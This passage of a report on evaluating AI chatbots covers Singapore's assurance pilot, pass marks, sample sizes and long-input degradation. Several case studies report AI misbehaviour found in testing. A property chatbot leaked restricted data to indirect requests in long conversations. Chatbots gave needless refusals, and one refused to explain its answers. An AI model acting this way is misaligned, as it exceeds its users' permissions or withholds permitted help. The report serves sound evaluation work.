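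Two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's public chatbot. PRISM Eval ran the adversarial tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how the other firm, Guardrails AI, used about 100 simulated conversations on each topic to look for invented answers, toxic language and needless refusals. One evaluator split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's documents. The other two were a public toxicity detector and a classifier for refusals, so not every "judge" in the pilot was a language model following a rubric. Guardrails AI checked its evaluators both before and after the main test.

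Guardrails AI compared the evaluators' verdicts with criteria it had discussed with the airport, and adjusted the evaluators over three or four rounds. After the main run, reviewers checked a sample of replies balanced by topic. The early rounds can catch a misunderstanding about what counts as a needless refusal before it affects every conversation. But an evaluator adjusted to fit a set of examples will probably do better on those examples than on new ones, so its error rates should be measured on replies that weren't used to adjust it.

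Balancing the sample by topic doesn't guarantee enough failures to measure how often the judge misses them, either. If 2% of replies contained invented facts, a sample of 200 would include about four such replies. Reviewing more of the replies the judge failed would mainly reveal false alarms, because the failures it missed are among the replies it passed. The airport case gives no sample size or error rates, so its readers, like the bank's, cannot correct a pass rate for the judge's mistakes.

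In the pilot's largest test, Verify AI sent an insurer's road-safety chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond its source document and 50,000 adversarial ones. The work took about 46 hours, compared with 620 for the bank's emails. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the firm calls AI judges "viable but unreliable without additional safeguards". It used human annotators to certify its judges and favoured those that were most consistent. The comparison with people matters more than consistency, because a judge that passes every answer is perfectly consistent. Another 100,000 questions would make the pass rate more precise but would not correct any mistake that the judge makes repeatedly.

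Verify AI also found that many of the "errors" in its accuracy scores were refusals to answer. A single accuracy figure counts refusals and wrong answers the same way, even though a driver might act on a wrong answer about stopping distances but can look elsewhere after a refusal.

### What remained confidential

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the test results, and the pilot's case studies describe methods and lessons without giving pass rates. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how specialist firms test AI products in practice and what difficulties they face. But it provides no evidence that the 17 products worked well, and the organisers did not certify any of them.

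Several of the testers also sell testing software, and ten used their own platforms. Some of the report's practical advice comes from guest articles by these firms. PwC, for instance, writes that it has so far seen no biased verdicts when the judge and the product use related models, but it gives no data. These firms have an interest in encouraging more testing with tools like theirs. Still, PwC warns clients against relying on AI judges alone, and the AI Verify Foundation expects several participants to find cheaper alternatives, such as fixed rules or smaller models.

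The foundation recommends that companies choose the risks that matter for the particular use, budget for making test data, look inside the application and calibrate AI judges against people. It adds that companies underestimate how much of their experts' time this takes. Every case above supports this, because experts had to supply the reference answers, explain the criteria or check the judge.

### The Sandbox and the move to agents

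The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (Techgoondu, 2025) reported that the programme would extend testing to AI agents and to risks such as data leakage. Participants have up to three months to test a product and publish a case study. Their baseline guidance is IMDA's Starter Kit, which grew out of the pilot.

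The rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keep results confidential by default and offer no regulatory approval. The rules explicitly allow testers to use the programme to win business, particularly testers who have already done one test for free. IMDA said it was working towards paying part of the testers' fees.

Some participants have since published more than the pilot did. City Developments Limited, a property group, has a chatbot called CityInsights that managers use to ask about sales, leases and hotels. A supervising agent checks the user's permissions and passes the question to a specialised agent, which retrieves the data. The testing firm Knovel Engineering examined about 1,000 interactions, using seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business. People decided whether each response passed.

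The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports that the chatbot generally resisted direct attempts to obtain restricted data, but in some longer conversations it answered an indirect request that it had refused in a fresh session. Single-question tests would have missed this. The developers fixed the problem, and Knovel's second round of tests confirmed the fix but found a new fault. The chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had explained them before. Knovel would have missed this fault if it had repeated only the tests that failed the first time.

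In one published example, Knovel reports that the chatbot gave the average time left on a property's leases as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. The second figure rounds to the first, although Knovel describes the difference as beyond expected rounding. The answers did break Knovel's requirement for the same number of decimal places, but that is a much smaller problem than retrieving the wrong figure. Knovel also found that the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure existed, which is more serious. The case study gives no pass rates, so readers cannot tell how common either problem was.

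Two other Sandbox cases, both tested by the firm AIDX, differ in how much of the judge's work people checked. The AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* covers a product that offers emotional support, mainly to users aged 7 to 17. The AI judge reliably flagged openly unsafe replies but was less reliable when a verdict required clinical judgement, so people reviewed all the automated results. For a job-matching tool on the recruitment site JobStreet, AIDX used about 5,000 artificial candidate profiles in its bias tests alone. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, people checked only a sample of the judge's verdicts, mainly to catch faulty prompts before they affected the whole test. Sampling seems reasonable when failures are easy to recognise, but it would have been a poor choice for the children's chatbot because the judge was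 weakest on the subtle replies.

Agents are now a larger part of the programme's work, and on 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a separate starter kit for testing them. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that includes identifying risks and designing tests. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. For CityInsights, that would mean checking the figure in the final answer, and also which database each agent searched and whether the user had permission to see it.

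## Pass marks and sample sizes in Singapore's Starter Kit

After a test produces a pass rate, someone has to decide whether it is high enough. In the pilot, each company decided this privately. IMDA's Starter Kit of January 2026 sets out an orderly procedure for deciding. The procedure is sound, but the advice on how many prompts to use is weaker, because a company can follow it exactly, see every prompt pass and still be unable to show that its product meets a pass mark of 95%.

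### Choosing risks and fixing the pass mark

IMDA divides testing into three steps: choosing the risks and setting the pass marks, running the tests, and examining the results. The five common risks it names are inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A company lists the ways people will use the product, asks which of the five risks could arise in each, and decides which would seriously harm people, its reputation or its legal position.

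One of the worked cases is CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. CREX ranked wrong figures as its top risk, because clients and auditors have to trust its reports. It also worried that someone might trick the software into reporting zero emissions, and that clients' data might leak. For the kitchen shop from earlier, the top risk would be wrong answers about returns. Leaks would matter if the shop's assistant can look up orders, and biased decisions would hardly arise. IMDA advises a small test even for minor risks.

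The company then sets a pass mark for each risk before it sees any results, so that it cannot adjust the mark to fit the score. For the worst failures the mark is a hard gate. IMDA wants no failures at all in tests for illegal content or for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. The shop might add a gate of its own: the assistant must never tell a customer that a kettle that gives electric shocks is safe to use. One such reply would block the release even if the other 999 were perfect. (IMDA also uses the term "hard gate" for minimum rates set by a regulator, such as 95% accuracy in fraud detection. Those are ordinary pass marks with legal force.)

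Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests that the product should do at least as well as the people who did the work before, competing products, its own previous version or the underlying model by itself. Setting these marks takes work. To use its staff as the standard, the shop would have to ask them the same questions and grade their replies with the same rubric.

When two versions are compared, a small gain can be due to chance. Suppose the old assistant passed 190 of 200 questions and the new one passes 192 of the same 200, having fixed six failures and introduced four. If the versions were equally good, each of those ten changes would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, and ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the new version is better, or even that it is no worse.

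For a novel product with nothing to compare it to, IMDA allows the company to base the pass mark on a quick test with part of the test set. This is the weakest option, because the company sees roughly how the product scores before it chooses the mark. The company should at least leave the prompts from the quick test out of the real test.

### Changing the mark after the test

Meeting the pass mark gives only a provisional pass. IMDA points out that a product with 99% accuracy may still be dangerous if the remaining 1% of answers are critical errors, so testers have to read the failures. They may then tighten the mark, or relax it if the failures are trivial or a later safeguard would catch them. Sometimes the test is at fault, for example when an AI judge has marked good answers as bad.

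Any change needs evidence and a written record, and marks "should not be quietly changed to achieve a pass". Suppose the shop's assistant passes 940 of 1,000 questions and the pass mark is 95%. The testers read the 60 failures and find that 25 are correct replies that leave out a link to the returns form. If the shop decides that the link doesn't matter, the pass rate rises to 96.5% and the product passes. That decision may be fair, but a buyer can distinguish it from one made just to get a pass only if the company publishes both pass rates and its reasons.

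### Litmus and its 95%

The guide's main example of a pass mark comes from Litmus, a service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built for public agencies to test their AI products. On its *Litmus* page, last updated in May 2025, GovTech calls the service a proof of concept and says developers can run the tests automatically as part of releasing new software.

According to IMDA, Litmus has 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, in categories that include security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. By default, at least 95% of a product's responses must be safe, but agencies can change this figure. The reasoning is that most users are benign and no product can resist every creative attack, so a government chatbot should withstand casual attempts to derail it and some slightly more sophisticated ones. Whatever the overall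 score, a single reply that could mislead citizens or that gives harmful specialised advice calls for investigation and a fix.

The default mark allows 80 unsafe replies out of 1,600. Few citizens write prompts like these, so this doesn't mean that one citizen in 20 would get an unsafe reply. But the average can hide a weak category. If the prompts were split evenly among four categories, all 80 failures could fall under specialised advice, and the product would then be safe on only 80% of prompts in that category. IMDA's third step, in which testers break down the results by category, would reveal this. With frequent automatic testing, developers who see the same 1,600 prompts at every release may fix the replies to those prompts without making the product safer on others.

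### What 50 prompts can show

IMDA says there is no "magic number" for the size of a test set but recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. It also recommends keeping the set small enough for people to review. This is reasonable advice for covering a topic, but it does not account for the pass mark, which heavily affects how many prompts a tester needs.

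Suppose the shop wants to show that its assistant would pass more than 95% of all questions about opened goods. It tests 50 and every reply passes. If the true pass rate were exactly 95%, the chance of 50 passes in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077

A product with a true pass rate of exactly 95% would pass all 50 tests 7.7% of the time. Claiming a rate above 95% at the usual 95% confidence level requires that figure to be below 5%, so 50 out of 50 is not enough. With that score, the shop can claim only that the true rate is above about 94.2%, and with 30 out of 30, only that it is above 90.5%. The smallest perfect score that establishes a rate above 95% is 59 out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485.

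Larger tests allow some failures. The last column of this table gives the chance that a good product, with a true pass rate of 97%, would pass the test.

| Prompts | Most failures allowed | Measured rate needed | Chance that a 97% product succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a perfect score is not enough | – | 0% |
| 59 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 19% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 28% |
| 1,600 | 65 | 95.9% | 99% |

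Under this rule, good products often fail small tests. A product that comfortably deserves to pass fails five times out of six with 59 prompts, but almost always passes with the number of prompts in Litmus.

Most companies will probably use a simpler rule and accept any measured rate of 95% or more. This makes small tests too lenient. With 50 prompts, 48 passes are enough, and a product with a true rate of only 90% reaches that threshold 11% of the time. With 30 prompts, 29 passes are enough, and the same product reaches that threshold 18% of the time. Even with 1,600 prompts, a measured rate of exactly 95% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94% to 96%, so the true rate could be above or below 95%.

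A company with 50 prompts for each of ten narrow topics has 500 in all. If their proportions match real use, that is enough to establish an overall pass rate above 95% with up to 16 failures. The 50 prompts for a single topic are too few to establish 95% for that topic alone. The shop could honestly say that its assistant meets the mark on returns in general, but it would need more prompts to say so about opened goods.

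All these figures hold only if the prompts are a random sample of the questions users ask and every grade is correct. An AI judge's mistakes add uncertainty.

### Rare failures and a mistaken footnote

Hard gates need much larger samples. If a product gives no dangerous replies to 50 prompts about self-harm, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. After 1,600 prompts with no dangerous replies, it could still be as high as about one in 530. IMDA accepts a version of this point, treating a clean result as a sign that the developer has dealt with the known cases and warning that the product may still fail in unusual ones.

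IMDA also says a product that fails a hard gate should be fixed and retested until it passes. If the retest uses the same prompts, a pass mainly shows that the developer fixed the product's answers to those prompts. The shop would need new questions about dangerous kettles to find out whether the fix works beyond them.

Safeer Mohiuddin estimates in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) that about 10,000 prompts per risk category are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. This estimate is mistaken, and a footnote in the guide repeats it.

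The correct number is easy to derive. If a share r of replies fail, the chance that n independent prompts reveal no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with confidence c, that chance has to fall to 1 − c, which gives:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − r)

With c = 0.9999 and r = 0.0001, n is about 92,000. The mistake may come from expecting one failure in 10,000 prompts when the failure rate is one in 10,000. That is the average, but there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failures. At the usual 95% confidence, the requirement is about 30,000 prompts, still three times the footnote's figure.

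IMDA uses the number to argue that brute-force testing may be impractical, and recommends adversarial testing and simulated users to look for rare failures directly. The correction strengthens that argument, since covering all five risks would take about 460,000 prompts. But the error could mislead a company that runs 10,000 prompts without a failure. From the footnote, the company could conclude that the failure rate is almost certainly below one in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about one in 3,300. A rate just below that limit would mean about 300 failures a year in a product that handles a million conversations annually.

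Another example in Mohiuddin's article has the same weakness. The article suggests measuring simulated tests by "failure density", such as one critical failure per 5,000 runs. A tester who sees one failure in 5,000 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,050.

### Why repeated runs are not new prompts

IMDA recommends running each prompt several times because a language model's answers vary, not as a way to enlarge the sample. It advises testers to look at the average, best and worst scores across runs. Testers on a small budget can run the full set once and repeat only a subset, such as the prompts that came close to failing.

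Repeating a test is a good way to find intermittent faults, and this can matter a great deal for hard gates. If the assistant gives a wrong answer to the kettle question one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time, while ten runs will all miss it only about 35% of the time.

But it doesn't measure how the assistant handles questions missing from the test set. Suppose the assistant always fails on 5% of customers' questions, perhaps those about gifts, and always passes the rest. A random set of 50 questions has a 7.7% chance of including none of the questions it fails. Running such a set 20 times would produce 1,000 passes out of 1,000, and the shop would know no more than it did after the first 50.

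Real products fall between the two extremes of always and sometimes. Statisticians use a standard formula for the number of independent prompts that repeated runs are worth:

effective sample = (prompts × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results are when the same prompt is run repeatedly. It is 0 if they vary as much as results for different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. With 50 prompts, 20 runs of each and a ρ of 0.8, the 1,000 outputs give about as much information as running 62 independent prompts once each.

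IMDA also suggests calculating a confidence interval across runs. If five runs of the same 50 prompts give 48, 48, 49, 48 and 48 passes, the interval across runs is about 95% to 97.5%. That interval describes only how consistently the product handles those 50 prompts. For questions in general, 48 passes out of 50 give an interval of roughly 87% to 99%. A report that gives the first interval without explaining it will make the test look far more precise than it was. Using 50 rewordings of one question causes a milder form of the same problem, because the rewordings often pass or fail together.

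### Can buyers compare self-set marks?

IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark because the same error can do much more harm in one app than in another. An invented fact matters little in an app that writes poetry but could matter a lot in one that screens immigrants. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adapts the same procedure and also ties the pass mark to the particular system.

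This is a good argument against using one pass mark for every product, but a much weaker one against a common mark for products that do the same job. Suppose two suppliers sell returns assistants to shops. One sets its mark at 90% and passes with a score of 92%, while the other sets its mark at 97% and fails with 96%. A shop that sees only who passed would buy the worse product, and the stricter supplier would learn to set a lower mark next time. Publishing the marks would help, but the scores would still be hard to compare because they come from different test questions.

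The foundation's free testing tool, Moonshot, has a similar limitation. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that the tool grades products from A to E but lets users choose how many prompts to run. An A on 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A on 2,000. The instructions describe the grades as useful for comparison but leave users to judge what is acceptable.

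Common scales do exist for hazards that many products share. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes AILuminate, which grades general-purpose chat systems across twelve categories of hazard. About half of its more than 24,000 prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test. IMDA includes it among the public tests it recommends. But the kitchen shop couldn't learn from a good AILuminate grade whether an assistant understands its returns policy. IMDA recommends no public test for biased decisions or data leaks, because what counts as a failure depends too much on the product.

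Testers who use the same test also need to follow the same procedure. In an exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same question-answering benchmark on the same model, Llama 3.1-405B. They followed the same broad strategy but designed their prompts differently, and the network concluded that such choices can significantly affect results. A common pass mark of 95% would mean little if one tester's method made it easier to reach than another's.

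The most promising compromise is probably a common minimum for each type of product, with a shared test method and the freedom to set a higher mark. Hard gates for illegal content could apply to almost every product. IMDA lists comparable results and pass marks as future work, and imagines leaderboards for finished products. For now, a certificate can truthfully record that a product met a mark the company set itself, but buyers cannot compare two such certificates unless they know the marks, the test sets and the number of prompts. CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* (2026) reports that IMDA is encouraging companies to give users a single place to check what a chatbot can do, how safe it is and how it uses their data. Companies could also publish their marks, test sets and number of prompts there.

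Singapore has so far standardised testing firms more than pass marks. On 14 October 2026 IMDA announced the first five accredited firms, which Chee lists as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that each firm's accreditation covers specific skills and not every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Assessors check the firms' services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation lasts 12 months and that companies that buy the tests remain responsible for deciding how much risk to accept.

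### The proposed standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8

Singapore has proposed an international standard that may eventually provide a common method. The proposal builds on the Starter Kit and aims to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts on benchmarking* (2026), issued jointly with IMDA on 20 April. Experts from more than 35 national bodies were due to discuss the proposal in Singapore that week.

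The full title is "Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI". According to ISO, the document will contain requirements and guidance on assessing quality, including safety, with methods such as adversarial testing. It will also cover how to analyse, interpret and document the results. ISO's summary does not mention pass marks, so the document could give testers a common method and still leave each company to decide what score is good enough. Because it covers systems that turn text into text, it may not help much with an agent that issues refunds.

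Publication seems unlikely soon. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025, seven months before Singapore's announcement. In early December 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, meaning it was newly registered, although a working group had prepared a draft. ISO classes the document as a technical specification, which needs less agreement among national bodies than a full international standard. ISO standards typically go through several years of review and voting before publication, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* notes.

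## Input length: the same task with more text around it

A product that meets its pass mark on short inputs can fall far below it on long ones. Suppose the customer with the kettle pastes in all her correspondence with the shop, 40 emails about four orders, and asks whether she can still return the kettle. The right answer hasn't changed, but the assistant now has to find the purchase date and the fact that the box was opened among thousands of words about other products and deliveries.

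Researchers measure the effect of input length by adding text while keeping the question and the necessary facts the same. If accuracy falls, the added text is the cause. Comparing customers' short questions with their long ones would not show this, because people who write at length often have more complicated problems. Researchers count length in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words.

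### Two facts in a growing pile of text

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested models on true-or-false questions that depend on two facts. In one task, one paragraph says which room a person is in, another describes that room's floor, and the model has to decide whether the person is in a room with, say, a marble floor. Levy and colleagues wrote 300 such problems and padded each from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. Average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, since half the statements were true.

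Those models are now old, and 3,000 tokens is a short input by today's standards. The design is still useful because it varied the kind of added text and the position of the facts separately. Accuracy fell even when the added text was only more copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so the model didn't have to find them among irrelevant text.

### Accepted length and usable length

Developers advertise a model's context window, the longest input it accepts, which can reach a million tokens. This technical limit does not measure the quality of the model's answers.

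Many tests of long inputs hide a fact in unrelated text and ask for it in nearly the same words, so a model can succeed by matching words. *NoLiMa* (2025) describes a harder test with as little word overlap as possible between question and fact. In the kettle thread, "we had our first cup of tea from it on Tuesday" would mean the box is open, though neither "box" nor "open" appears. In this test, an input length counts as effective if the model keeps at least 85% of its score on short inputs.

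That threshold suits comparisons between models but is too lenient for a certificate. A product that scores 98% on short inputs could fall to 83.3% on longer ones and still be within its effective length. A product's usable length should be the greatest length at which it still meets its pass mark.

### Distraction, position and length itself

Added text could hurt a model's performance by distracting it, by moving the needed fact to where the model is more likely to miss it, or by making the input longer. A company can filter out distracting documents or move the important passage, but if length itself is the problem, it has to shorten the input.

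The evidence is mixed on whether related or unrelated text distracts a model more. *UNREAL* (2026) describes a test in which the necessary passage was always present. Passages that a search system had retrieved for the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as the number increased. Levy and colleagues mostly found that extracts from unrelated books did more harm than paragraphs from similar problems, possibly because they had removed any paragraph that mentioned the same people, so the similar text contained nothing a model could mistake for evidence. The shop's emails about other kettles would be more like the retrieved passages.

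As of 2026, a model's accuracy still depends on where the supporting sentence appears in the input. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results for three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the input.

The case for length itself comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They ruled out the other explanations one at a time:

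1. They put the evidence first, the filler next and the question last, and asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems. Its accuracy on those problems was nevertheless 24.2% lower than on the short versions.
2. They replaced the filler with blank space, which should distract very little. Llama and a second small model, Mistral, still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 blank tokens.
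3. They moved the evidence next to the question, with the blank space before both. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama.
4. They blocked the two models from attending to the filler at all. Llama's score on school maths problems still dropped by 19.6 points, from 86.1%.

The blank space lowered scores much less for larger commercial models. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on school maths and the same on adding up variables, while Gemini 2.0 scored about 6 points higher on school maths. The results for Claude are hard to use because the paper gives identical figures for two unrelated tasks. Length alone can therefore lower scores, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

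Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model copied out the relevant evidence and then answered from the copy in a fresh prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. A product whose search component passes on only the relevant emails does something similar, and may handle long threads better than its underlying model would. It could also do worse if the search leaves out the email with the purchase date.

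### How much of the effect remains in 2026

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tests models on olympiad maths problems and graduate-level science questions preceded by long extracts from Shakespeare. The models "reason" in writing before they answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Maths alone | Maths after Shakespeare | Science alone | Science after Shakespeare |
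|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the losses are between 1 and 10 points. A loss of two or three points on 400 maths problems could be chance, but gpt-oss-120b's loss of almost 21 points on science is too large to be chance.

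The models identified the Shakespeare as irrelevant but then reasoned less. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote about a third as many reasoning tokens as it did without the extract. To find out why, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning by another model, Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text in front, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens in front. With the added text, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often, and seems to have skipped some of its double-checking. In a separate experiment with two of the models in the table, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems, so a test set of easy questions could miss the effect.

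Answering questions about documents is closer to what many products do. According to *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One lost nothing, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

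The strongest models now find plainly stated facts in very long inputs. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models inputs of 512,000 tokens, and the models scored close to the maximum on recall. But they often did no better than simple guessing strategies when they had to follow a long series of changes, such as balls moving between cups. An assistant faces a similar task when a customer amends an order 15 times. The results on following changes are weaker evidence about length, because longer inputs also contained more changes to follow. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to use code, which a real product might allow.

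Some recall tasks are still difficult for models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with eight related items hidden in the text. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 out of 100 across lengths up to 128,000 tokens but only 47.3 across lengths up to a million. Its score for learning a task from examples in the input barely fell over the same range, averaging 98.0. A good result at one length or on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about others. Extending the range lowered overall scores by between 8.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 60.5% (a version of GLM-4.7).

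### Conversations that reveal the task bit by bit

A conversation can go wrong before it becomes a long input. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return a kettle?" The assistant assumes that the box is unopened and replies that she has 60 days. She adds that she bought it 40 days ago, and then that she has used it. The assistant now has all the facts it needs, but its input also includes its earlier wrong answer.

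*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks. The researchers gave each model the full task in one message, and separately had a simulated user reveal the same information a piece at a time. Scores were an average of 39% lower when the information came a piece at a time. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on writing database queries. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. Scores stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the rewording explained little of the loss.

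The length of the conversation also explained little of the decline. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse as soon as the information was split across two messages. Models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then stick to those assumptions. They also became less consistent. When Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times, a model's good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points, more than double the gap when all the information came in one message.

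In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and again found losses that depended on the task and model. They then replayed the conversations with the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". In a subset of 264 conversations, this raised scores by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. Repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply gave almost the same gain, 6.8 points. In those conversations, the content of the old replies lowered the scores, and their length hardly mattered. Across all 2,973 conversations the gain was only 2.7 points, so the model's earlier replies explain only part of the loss.

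Products that search documents can also fail because the search goes wrong. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods. Spreading a question over several messages reduced answer quality by 11.7% on average, or 16.3% if the product searched using only the newest message. In the shop's case, a search for "I've used it" would probably not find the returns policy. The search method with the best results on single questions lost the most points in conversation. These figures may understate the problem, because they scored each conversation by its best answer, even if the user had seen several wrong ones.

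*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) covers threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may come from harder follow-up questions rather than the longer conversation, and the test had no single-message version of each thread to separate the two.

The causes are still in dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. In support, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to recover 92–100% of their single-message performance, though they write that even leading models still show the gap. The kettle customer gets a wrong answer whatever the cause, so a test should present the same tasks both in one message and spread over several,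 with repeated runs of each.

### Testing by length band

The first step is to find out how long real inputs are. Input length includes everything the model receives, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages. A customer's six-word question can arrive with 20,000 tokens of other text.

Testers can sort a month of inputs into bands by length and sample enough from each. The shortest band needs as much attention as the longest. A short message such as "Kettle broken" has no purchase date or clear request, so the best reply is probably a clarifying question, and the rubric has to allow for that.

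Suppose the shop's assistant passes 98% of short inputs and 70% of long ones. If a tenth of the test inputs are long, the average is:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

The assistant meets a pass mark of 95%. But if 40% of real inputs are long, the reweighting formula from the electricity case gives:

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%

The assistant would meet the threshold only if long inputs made up less than about 10.7% of real use. With 1,000 tests, of which 100 are long, the estimate of 86.8% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, nearly all of it from the long inputs. Splitting the same 1,000 tests equally between short and long inputs would halve that margin.

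Two bands can still hide a lot. The table divides the same invented results into four, with 200 tests in each.

| Input | Share of real use | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short or incomplete | 10% | 93% | 88.6–95.8% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 99% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Long | 30% | 80% | 73.9–85.0% |
| Very long | 10% | 40% | 33.5–46.9% |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | 86.8% | about 85–89% |

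A report should give this curve as well as the overall figure. The shop could act on it, for example by sending very long threads to a person.

Huang and colleagues combine results at different lengths by calculating the area under the curve. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it does not weight each length by real use. In their scores for lengths up to a million tokens, the range above 512,000 counts for about half of the result on each task, though hardly any of the shop's customers would send inputs that long.

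Testing on real long inputs measures the pass rate in use but does not isolate the effect of length, so a tester also needs padded versions of ordinary questions. The shop could ask 200 questions alone and then repeat them inside old correspondence, with the key fact at the start, in the middle or at the end. If 30 questions that passed alone now fail and only two that failed alone now pass, the added text almost certainly lowered the pass rate.

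Some inputs will be too long for the product, which may reject them or cut them without warning. Leaving these inputs out makes the curve look too good, because the customer gets no answer or one based on only part of the thread. The report should count them as failures and list them separately from wrong answers, since the developer would fix them differently.

### When the judge has to read the long input too

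An AI judge that checks the reply against all 40 emails faces the same difficulty as the assistant. If both overlook the email with the purchase date, the assistant tells the customer she can return the kettle, and the judge passes the reply.

Mistakes of this kind flatten the curve. Suppose the judge passes 98% of good replies at any length, but fails 90% of bad replies to short inputs and only 50% of bad replies to long ones. The measured pass rates would be:

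- **Short inputs:** 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 10% = 96.2%
- **Long inputs:** 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 50% = 83.6%

The true drop is 28 points, but the test report would show less than 13. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each length band.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on choosing the better of two replies to a long input, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. Kev-4B, a small model that selects from set options, scored 78% at 4,000 tokens, about 20 points lower at 8,000, and 44% at 64,000. The 44% is based on only nine cases, four of them correct, and has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 73%. Two other judges scored about 46% overall because they rejected most of the longest inputs, but they got at least 70% right of those they accepted. A cheap judge that works well on short chats may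 be useless for long documents.

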